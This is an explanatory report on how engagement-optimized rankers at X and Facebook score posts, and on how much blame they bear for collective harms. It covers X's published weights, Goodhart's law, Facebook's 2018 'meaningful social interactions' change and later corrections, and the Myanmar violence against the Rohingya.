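# Engagement-optimized recommenders and collective harm: misspecified objectives at societal scale

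## How feeds are ranked, and how a ranking objective can be wrong

A recommender, or ranker, is the system that selects and orders the posts, groups or accounts that a social media platform shows each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) all open by default on an algorithmic feed, which a ranker assembles for each user, often from accounts the user does not follow. The older design, the chronological feed, shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without any prediction. Rankers on the large platforms work mainly from engagement, meaning recorded reactions to a post such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent. They estimate how likely a user is to react to each post and put the posts with the highest expected engagement at the top.

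Human rights organizations, journalists, legislators and former employees have blamed this design for harm to whole groups of people. The best-known cases are the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the riots in England and Northern Ireland in the summer of 2024. Critics argue that a system that maximizes engagement will spread whatever provokes people, and that rumor and anger reliably do. Others usually reply that people pass on the same material without a ranker, and that organizers, politicians and broadcasters matter more. Both accounts can be partly right. Apportioning the blame requires knowing what a ranker computes, what it was meant to achieve, and what would have happened without it.

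### From candidate posts to a feed

X is the best example because it has published its formula. In a 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called Twitter's (now X's) ranker a standard engagement predictor like those most major platforms use, and noted that no major platform had published its ranking weights before.

Each time someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. In 2023, by Twitter's description, this step cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500, and only those were then scored. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they didn't. To find the latter, the system looked at what the user's contacts and people with similar tastes had engaged with, and it sorted users and posts into about 145,000 overlapping communities. Engagement already mattered at this stage.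 A model named Real Graph predicted how likely two users were to interact, and the higher the prediction, the more of one user's posts became candidates for the other's feed.

Next, a neural network with about 48 million parameters used thousands of features of each candidate post to predict ten probabilities, including the chances that the user would like it, repost it, or reply to it. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which reports a large experiment on the platform, lists the broad kinds of features: the post's content, the user's past behavior, the engagement the author's earlier posts received, and the history between user and author.

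The ranker then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company has given to that action. The network learns the probabilities from data, whereas the weights are a decision by the company. This sum is the ranking objective, the quantity the ranker maximizes. (Facebook adopted a weighted sum of the same kind in 2018, under the name "meaningful social interactions".)

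The system then applies filters and adjustments, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen, and mixes in ads before it displays the feed. Twitter ran this sequence about five billion times a day, and each run took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

Users' reactions to the displayed feed then go back into the network as training data, which creates a feedback loop. Users can react only to posts they see, so the data lean toward the kinds of posts that earlier versions of the ranker favored. Authors who watch their engagement numbers also write more of whatever got a response.

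### A worked example

In the formula of 2023 a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5; *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses these published weights in a simulation of the ranker. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", and −369 for a report. (The numbers in circulation do not all agree. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, put a reply at 27 retweets, double the ratio above. Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.)

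This example uses invented probabilities for one viewer and two invented posts: a photograph of a neighbor's new dog and a comment sneering at the people who live across town.

| Reaction | Weight | Pleasant post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.05 | 2% → 0.01 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% → 0.01 | 1% → 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% → 0.0675 | 5% → 0.675 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0% → 0 | 0.2% → −0.148 |
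| **Score** | | **0.1275** | **0.547** |

The sneer scores more than four times as high as the dog post with a fifth of the likes, entirely because of replies. The formula has no term for what a reply contains, so congratulations and insults count the same. Negative feedback lowers the sneer's score, and the dog post ranks higher once the probability of that feedback passes about 0.77%, or roughly one viewer in 130. But a person who dislikes a post may well argue with it instead of opening a menu to complain, and that reply raises the score.

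The outcome also depends on the reply weight, which somebody at the company picked. With everything else in the table fixed, the provocative post ranks higher if that weight is above about 4.2 and lower if it is below.

### X's ranker in late 2026

X has since rebuilt the system but still scores posts by a weighted combination of predicted reactions. As X described it in May 2026, a component named Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and one named Phoenix finds posts from everywhere else. A transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on the company's Grok model then predicts the user's reactions.

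Code without weights reveals little about such a system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) counted 30 weight parameters in X's older public repository. All of them default to zero and most can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code is compatible with nearly any objective. X released the working values on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) reported them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site. The company has kept changing them. The most recent figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

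| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Around 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between mutual followers |
| Copying the link to share it | no term | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, any negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The weights in X's August release multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes and reports. Readers quickly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. The average predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

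Under the August weights, the invented sneering post still scores higher than the invented dog post, at 0.184 to 0.085, but the margin is smaller, and the sneering post now ranks below the dog post once negative feedback passes about 0.43%. After the sum, Antipov reports, X halves the score of each further post by the same author, down to a minimum of a quarter, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. A separate component then spreads similar posts apart, which lowers the total score somewhat.

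Even with the weights, outsiders cannot work out who gains from the ranker, because the probabilities come from a trained model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an expert comment from a German media research institute, argues that the model has learned to favor populist and far-right material simply because such material draws more reactions. That is plausible, but only measurements of real feeds can test it. When Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported the release, commenters immediately questioned whether X runs the code it publishes. Social Media Today noted that X had promised regular updates to the 2023 release but failed to keep it current.

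### Proxies, misspecified objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something one wants but cannot measure directly. Twitter said the goal of its feed was to serve relevant posts, and it trained its network on likes, reposts and replies, using engagement as a proxy for relevance. Engagement is also a proxy for revenue. As Messing explains the business reasoning, engaging posts keep people logged in, so they see more ads.

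An objective is misspecified if maximizing it leads to results that its designers, its users or society don't want. These groups may want different things. For example, a feed full of quarrels might hold attention and sell ads even though its users would say, if asked, that they wanted fewer quarrels. Such answers are called stated preferences, and they often differ from what users click on.

A feed might also satisfy its users completely and still injure other people, which is third-party harm. The score contains only the predicted reactions of the person about to see the post, so a false rumor about a named man, or about everyone of his religion, is ranked without counting its effect on them. According to Antipov, a complaint on X affects ranking only if the post reached the complainer through the home feed. This rule stops organized groups from burying a post by reporting it en masse,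 but it also means that a person who learns of a rumor about himself from a friend's link cannot change its ranking by reporting it, although moderators may still act. Formal work on incomplete objectives covers the general problem, in which an optimizer sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. In a feed, selection alone is enough to produce this effect. Suppose that replies track good conversation fairly well across all posts. The ranker shows only the top few out of 1,500, and the posts with the highest predicted replies will include an unusually large share that draw replies for some other reason, such as a false claim that people want to correct. The more strongly the system selects for predicted replies,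 the less reliably they indicate good conversation among the top posts.

Authors adapt to what a ranking rewards. X's ranking rewarded predicted replies, some authors began writing posts to solicit them, and X had to find a way to stop rewarding those posts. On 19 November 2026, Mick reports, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to such a post do not count toward its rank, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this exclusion was active. If the invented sneer carried that label, its score under the August weights would drop from 0.184 to about −0.066. But it might not get the label, because a sneer draws replies without asking for any.

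Some proxies are worse than others. Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula did not predict dwell time (how long a user pauses over a post), because people stare at things they would never endorse. He also approved of the heavy weight on negative feedback, which gives users some way to correct their feeds. X's ranker has since moved toward time spent. By late 2026, according to Mick's reading, it gave a bonus of 0.385 for a predicted click followed by a stay of ten seconds or more.

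### Amplification depends on the baseline

Critics say that rankers amplify harmful posts. Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from ranking relative to a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a post counts as amplified at all. Suppose a post reaches 600 people through the algorithmic feed. That is three times the 200 people who would have seen it in a chronological feed, but a quarter fewer than the 800 who would have seen it under a ranker that counted only likes.

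Most studies use the chronological feed as the baseline, which is reasonable because users can picture it and platforms can supply it. But it is not neutral, since it favors accounts that post often and posts written shortly before the user looked. Giving a few people a chronological feed also does not recreate a platform without ranking. In the experiment behind *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Twitter kept a control group off the ranked timeline and excluded the group's data from the training of its ranking models. But the people whom control users followed still read ranked feeds and shared some of the posts they found there, so ranking indirectly affected what the control group saw.

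The formula doesn't show how much a post is amplified either. The 2023 code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the reach, because a score affects reach only through a feedback loop between users and the ranker. Depending on the user and the post, the gain could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. No one outside the company could know the actual gain, and the company would know only if it had run the test.

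### Three counterfactuals and the rival causes

Saying that a ranker caused harm means that events would have gone differently without it. "Without it" can mean three different things, and each kind of study provides evidence about only one.

Some studies compare having a platform with having no platform at all, either by comparing places or periods with and without access to it or by paying people to deactivate their accounts. This measures the combined effect of everything the platform does, including ranked posts, private messages, groups, and letting a stranger reach thousands of people for free. A large effect would show that the platform mattered, but not how much the ranker contributed.

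An engagement-ranked feed can be compared with the same platform without an engagement ranker. Researchers can do this by randomly assigning some users to a chronological feed and comparing them with the rest. This isolates the effect of ranking well, but only for those users during the weeks of the study, while everyone around them stays on the ranked feed. If the harm depends on many people being influenced together, as when a whole town comes to believe something in one evening, changing the feeds of scattered individuals may miss most of it.

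Engagement ranking can also be compared with ranking for a different objective. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* does this in a simulation where only the scoring rule varies. This comparison is closest to the decision a designer faces, and a comparison with chronological order cannot replace it. Engagement ranking and chronological order might do equal damage in different ways, so a study that finds no difference between them would not show whether another objective would do much less.

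Whichever comparison a study makes, factors other than the ranker could explain the result. Organizers recruit and plan, and many would do so over any channel. People pass rumors to friends on messaging services that don't rank content. Group and invitation features let a few people enroll thousands in a day, and while a recommender may suggest the group, a direct invitation doesn't depend on any post's score. Moderation also matters, because a post that moderators remove within an hour has little time to spread under any ranking formula. Newspapers and broadcasters repeat claims to audiences larger than most accounts reach. The state may also run the propaganda itself or decline to send the police.

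These causes usually occur together. Amnesty International's *UK: Technical Explainer on X's Recommender System* (2025) describes X's algorithmic design as central to spreading the falsehoods behind the 2024 riots. It also describes influential far-right figures who pushed the false story, accounts that posed as news outlets, a company that had dismissed moderators and readmitted banned users, false claims that spread on every social platform, and years of hostility to Muslims and migrants in Britain. All of these could have been present with a chronological feed.

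## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

The best record of how people's feeds change when a company alters its ranking objective comes from Facebook, which kept its ranking weights secret but spent years testing changes to them on its users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and news organizations obtained redacted copies. Almost everything outsiders know about Facebook's weights and ranking tests up to 2020 comes from leaks, mostly hers. Employees wrote many of the documents to argue for a change, and journalists chose which ones to quote, so the record probably leans toward what went wrong.

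### Weights set in a month

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people kept posting less about their own lives, as they had for years. In September 2021 Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from leaked memos that staff feared users might eventually leave. The teams that studied the decline never established its cause, but they suspected that video and other professional material had crowded out ordinary users' posts.

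*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" The Facebook employee who wrote it argued that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding a friend, because the feed will rarely show posts from people with whom one has little in common. People then accumulate friends they barely know and share less about themselves. If that is right, ranking had helped cause the decline that Facebook was trying to reverse with a new ranking objective. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee still thought ranking was probably good.

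The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and had a little over a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, quotes a leaked note of 21 December that describes how the team decided. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments to predict how many further posts people would write. The team therefore judged how meaningful an interaction was partly by how likely it was to get the author to post again.

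These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words, and a message or reshare could also qualify with a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the closeness of the two people, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different points for RSVPs.)

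The survey did not support all of these choices. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the form of the interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Yet points varied 30-fold by form, while a stranger's interaction kept almost a third of its value. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society also pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

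Staff called the resulting metric MSI. It added up interactions that had already happened, and teams used it to judge whether a change to the feed had worked. The ranker used predictions to raise that total. One of them, "downstream MSI," moved a post up in someone's feed if other people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook's formula, unlike X's, factored in people other than the viewer, but only as a source of more engagement. A rumor likely to start arguments three reshares away scored higher because of those arguments.

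### The company's case, and the first results

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would put friends and family ahead of public content and would favor posts that start conversations. These aims can conflict, since a news story that strangers fight over also starts conversations. Mosseri said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. Staff also discussed a motive that the company publicized less, which was to stop the decline in engagement.

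When the leaks appeared, a spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was based on significant internal and external research and that Facebook had tested it three times, at different strengths, on a subset of users. She denied that it was a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. Mosseri's announcement supports that last point, and emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. In 2018, Facebook changed the relative weights of these signals and the goal against which it judged its teams.

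The change met that goal. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Reports conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a November 2019 note that Metz saw lists time spent on the News Feed among the measures that rose. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, however, many users told data scientists that their feeds had got worse. Commenting was a proxy for what users wanted, a feed worth reading, and within months the two had begun to diverge.

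The gains also varied by country. By April 2018, staff had found that reliance on MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India. By the end of September, Facebook was mixing in more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase sessions, the number of times people open the app.

### Publishers and parties change what they post

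In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive things publishers made were going viral. He cited a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed had trouble reaching readers with its posts about animals and self-care. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

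Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own analysis supported part of his complaint. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them drew more negative comments, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a contentious subject could produce both the clicks and the comments, but the cause makes little difference to a publisher deciding what to make next.

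In April 2019, Facebook researchers who had visited Europe reported that political parties there also said the 2018 change rewarded negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Poland spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

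These are the strongest signs that the objective altered what people produced as well as what the ranker selected. But they are testimony from politicians, who have an incentive to blame Facebook rather than themselves for their attacks, and nobody appears to have checked the Polish estimate against the party's posts. One security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of fall 2017, but the clashes alone could account for that increase. A Facebook spokesman similarly pointed out to Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

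Evidence from outside the company is thinner. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which engagement with local Republican groups' posts jumped after the change, although local Democratic groups posted more often. Because 2018 was an election year, it is hard to attribute the whole rise to the ranking algorithm.

### Angry reactions and long chains of reshares

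Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on posts with political or health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) used leaked documents to trace the debate that followed. An employee had warned early on that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg had told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, although the click led Facebook to show them more of it.

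The "love" reaction got the same bonus as "angry", and people used it about 25 times as often, according to a 2021 rebuttal in Reason. The counts, from a 2020 document, were 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources. That is a good reason to doubt that the angry weight alone made Facebook an angry place, but it could still have contributed, because the ranker compares individual posts. An expected angry reaction from a viewer earned a post five times as much credit as an expected like, however rare anger was elsewhere. Comments, worth up to 30 points each, probably rewarded quarrels more than the emoji did.

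Researchers at Facebook also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, and they blamed the heavy weight on reshares for making angry voices louder. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He proposed this because harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them.

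### Corrections and what they cost

Facebook's later changes are better evidence about the objective than the complaints are. When staff test a new weight on some users and keep the old one for others, elections and clashes affect both groups alike. Such tests compare one ranking objective with another. (A test in February 2018 without ranking made a different comparison.)

Facebook took years to stop giving angry reactions extra weight. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In July 2019 staff proposed cutting several reactions to the value of one like or to zero, but managers stopped the worldwide version at the last minute because they were reluctant to value some emotions above others. In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. Around the end of September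 2020, it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The leaked accounts do not include the size of these effects. In the same round of changes, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which people posted to push content up the feed. Each had counted as much as 15 likes, so removing them may have caused some of the improvement.

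The downstream term was harder to remove. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. In April Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. By her account he was open to a test but doubted that the company could "go broad", and would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook was therefore judging a change to its objective by how much it lowered that same objective. If the change worked by discouraging comments on false or hateful posts, the lost comments would have counted against it.

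Because the correction applied only to civic and health posts, it missed any civic post that the classifier, a model that sorts posts by subject, failed to recognize. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal Facebook post that gives no year, explains that this classifier missed much of the relevant content in many "at-risk countries", the company's term for places with a raised danger of violence. Removing the downstream term for all posts would need no classifier. The team planned to try this for a month in most of the top-risk countries outside the US, along with two other changes: slowing posts that were moving quickly down a reshare chain, and demoting posts that were two or more reshares deep. Each country's test would cover 4% of users, with a quarter of them as controls, and the team would track inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and sessions.

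The team meant these measures for crises only. When a colleague asked whether the evidence on reshare depth came only from the US, the reply was that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content fall. The proposal matters for the question of blame because it shows that Facebook's staff thought the danger lay in how posts spread. They wanted to slow the spread of all posts, including harmless ones, because they could not reliably identify the harmful ones in the countries where a mistake would do the most harm.

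In November 2020, before Haugen's disclosures, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported on another correction, tested in experiments that employees called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened the app less often. The team then tested a weaker version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce how often people opened the app, and Facebook adopted it.

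An internal summary called the first results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and gave that decrease as the reason for trying again. A spokesman replied that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. Both can be true, but the summary leaves little doubt that the effect on sessions determined which version Facebook kept. The fall in sessions does not show whether users were worse off. People might open Facebook less because the feed has become dull, or because they no longer have an argument to check on.

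Facebook also held back changes for reasons other than commercial caution. Staff built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rules but provoke many hateful comments, and Facebook used it only in groups. Two people with knowledge of the decision told Roose and colleagues that applying it to pages would have affected mainly right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied a political motive and said that hostile commenters could have used the tool to get a page demoted.

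Facebook demoted a suspect post by halving its score, but this did not always work. The average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. Facebook also gave live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to use the feature, then capped the weight at 60 immediately after the attack on the US Capitol.

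### Less politics, then more

After the attack, Facebook began to reduce political content in general in the feed. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests in February 2021 in *Political Content in Feeds*, a page the company kept updating for four years. In August 2021 Facebook began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts and more on predicted negative feedback. It applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022. In effect, Facebook dropped the central idea of MSI for political posts because it had decided that a comment on one was poor evidence that anyone valued the post.

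The company briefly went much further than it had announced. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Zuckerberg and the board had considered several options in late 2021 and ordered staff to demote "sensitive" topics as far as possible. Views of high-quality news publishers then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the result. The company, by then renamed Meta, softened the policy. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2023) that people had wanted to see less politics but still be able to engage with it. By the company's count, politics made up about 6% of what Americans saw on Facebook in 2020 and less than 3% in November 2022 (Schultz 2020, *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?*, later updated).

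Outside researchers could measure this change without leaks. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.2 million posts from 40 US news organizations with posts from 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues. Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, a much larger drop than any in 2018, while reactions to the other pages rose. The news organizations did not post less, and visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly steady, so ranking is the most likely cause. Low-quality outlets lost the most over the whole period. This differs from the Journal's account of 2022, but the two used different measures of quality and reach.

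*A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) found that average views per post for re-elected members of Italy's parliament fell 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000. The fall began in the autumn of 2021, about ten months before Facebook announced the worldwide change. A set of fringe accounts, mostly hostile to vaccines and official institutions, lost only a little reach per post. They adapted to the new weights, as producers had to the old ones, this time by posting so much more that their total weekly reach rose.

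Meta reversed the policy on 7 January 2025. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, the company now commits to treating politics more like other subjects. It again recommends political posts from accounts that people don't follow, though users can ask to see fewer. Talaga and colleagues, whose data run to February 2025, found that reactions to US news rose again, especially to low-quality sources. The Italian members of parliament recovered only 65% of their earlier reach.

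### Facebook's stated goals in 2026

Facebook no longer describes its feed as a place mainly for friends to talk. A 2022 internal memo, "Building the Discovery Engine", set out a plan to compete with TikTok by recommending posts from accounts that users don't follow, as Every's *Facebook’s Capitulation* recounts. By the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts made up about 20% of what Americans saw in the feed, and recommendations from unconnected accounts made up about 37%, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026).

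Meta now says the feed aims to show people what they will find "most valuable and relevant" (*Facebook Feed AI system*, June 2026). The ranker scores about 500 posts from a user's friends, groups and pages. Most of the predictions Meta lists in that description concern behavior, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, open it full screen or follow a link. On an undated page of its transparency site, Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models. One of the most influential predicts how many further comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which is very close to the old downstream term. Meta places the prediction that the user will find the post worth their time in a less influential group, but it does not publish the weights.

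Meta has since made more use of surveys in other parts of its ranking. In 2023 it said it was moving political ranking away from engagement and toward what people say is informative or worth their time. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a short-video model that learns from a survey of users' interests, and argues that likes and watch time are not enough. Meta reports that the model raised satisfaction, retention and engagement together, so the company did not have to choose between them. In *2026* (2026), published the same month, Meta said that better ranking had raised views of feed and video posts by 7% in the last quarter of 2025. The video survey asks viewers about their own interests, unlike the "bad for the world" survey, which asked about effects on everyone else.

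## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

The gravest harm that critics attribute to Facebook's ranker came before MSI. In August 2017, less than five months before Facebook announced it, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. Soldiers killed thousands of people, committed widespread rape and burned hundreds of villages, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled in The Gambia's case against Myanmar that the killings and sexual violence amounted to state-sponsored genocide, as van den Berg and Deutsch (2026) reported in *Top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide against Muslim Rohingya*.

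The ruling establishes the state's responsibility. Facebook's contribution remains in dispute, and it is even harder to determine how much of it came from ranking.

### From Rakhine in 2012 to the army's campaign

Myanmar's military rulers censored all publications until 2011, and almost nobody was online. When the country opened up, smartphones generally came with the Facebook app installed, and shopkeepers often created profiles for their customers. From July 2016, people could use a basic or text-only version of Facebook without paying for data. For many people, Facebook was the main or only source of news. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how Facebook's growth coincided with the violence against the Rohingya.

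| Period | Violence | Internet and Facebook use | Burmese-speaking moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Attacks in Rakhine | 0.23% of people online in 2011 | No figure |
| 2014 | Mandalay riots | Hundreds of thousands of Facebook users | One, based in Dublin |
| 2016–17 | Army campaigns in Rakhine | 10 million Facebook users in 2016; 26% of people online in 2017 | Never disclosed for 2017 |
| 2018 | | About 20 million Facebook users | "Dozens" more, by Meta's account |

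Three Muslim men were suspected of raping and murdering a Buddhist woman who died in Rakhine in May 2012. On 3 June a crowd of about 300 stopped a bus in Toungup township and beat ten Muslim passengers to death. Several waves of violence followed, mainly between Buddhist Rakhine civilians and Muslims, and the security forces at times supported the Buddhists. The International Crisis Group noticed inflammatory posts online that June but thought they were unlikely to have been decisive because so few people had internet access. The Rohingya whom Amnesty interviewed say relations with their neighbors collapsed in 2012, when Facebook could have reached only a tiny fraction of the population directly.

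Facebook's role was much clearer two years later. In July 2014, a false rumor spread online that two Muslim tea shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu, a prominent nationalist monk, shared it on his Facebook page and wrote that "all Burmans must be ready". Four days of riots left two people dead and at least 14 injured. Officials tried repeatedly to contact Facebook, got no answer, and blocked the site in Mandalay. At the time, the company had one moderator for Myanmar who could read Burmese. Its interface there was available only in English until 2015.

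The army's campaigns followed attacks by an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, in October 2016 and on 25 August 2017, when its fighters also massacred Hindu villagers. Soldiers responded by attacking the whole Rohingya population of northern Rakhine, often with the help of local vigilantes, and drove out more than 80% of it, although the army described its response as "clearance operations" against insurgents.

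### The case against Facebook and its ranker

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. Its investigators found more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims. One post came from a meteorologist with 1.5 million followers, who urged people to secure the country's "west gate" against a common enemy. The post drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and several commenters called for the "eradication" of the Rohingya.

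In 2018 the mission called the role of social media significant. It had no doubt that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had made people more receptive to calls for violence, and it described the link between this speech and real attacks as "more than circumstantial". These findings concern what people posted and what followed, and don't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking algorithm from that of the rest of the platform. The mission also asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

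Amnesty took up that request. Meta had long maintained that Facebook was a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that it had failed to moderate adequately, according to *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (PBS News, 2022). Amnesty disputed that Facebook was neutral, arguing that its feed and recommendation features, built to hold people's attention for advertisers, had spread incitement further than it would otherwise have gone. On this view, more moderators would not have solved the problem. According to an internal document from July 2019, Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech.

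Amnesty's best evidence comes from the documents that Haugen leaked. In August 2019 an employee wrote that the company had "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook. According to a memo from that December, Facebook could stop giving harmful material "unnatural distribution" even if it could never remove all of it.

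Amnesty also cites a study of the Rwandan genocide as evidence that propaganda can cause killing. The economist David Yanagizawa estimated that killings were 65 to 77% higher in villages that received a radio station's hate broadcasts. This supports the claim that Facebook contributed to the violence by carrying hate speech, but offers little support for the claim that its ranking did, since a radio station sends everyone the same program.

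### Ranking in Myanmar before 2018

The main weakness in Amnesty's case is the dates of its evidence. The employees' most damaging statements come from 2019, after the switch to MSI, and they describe Facebook in general. Amnesty also cites internal studies from 2012 onward that pointed to possible harm from the company's algorithms, and research from 2016 that concluded "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. This older material bears on what Facebook knew, but the research was not about Myanmar. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to keep its systems from amplifying hatred there, the company declined to discuss that period because of pending lawsuits.

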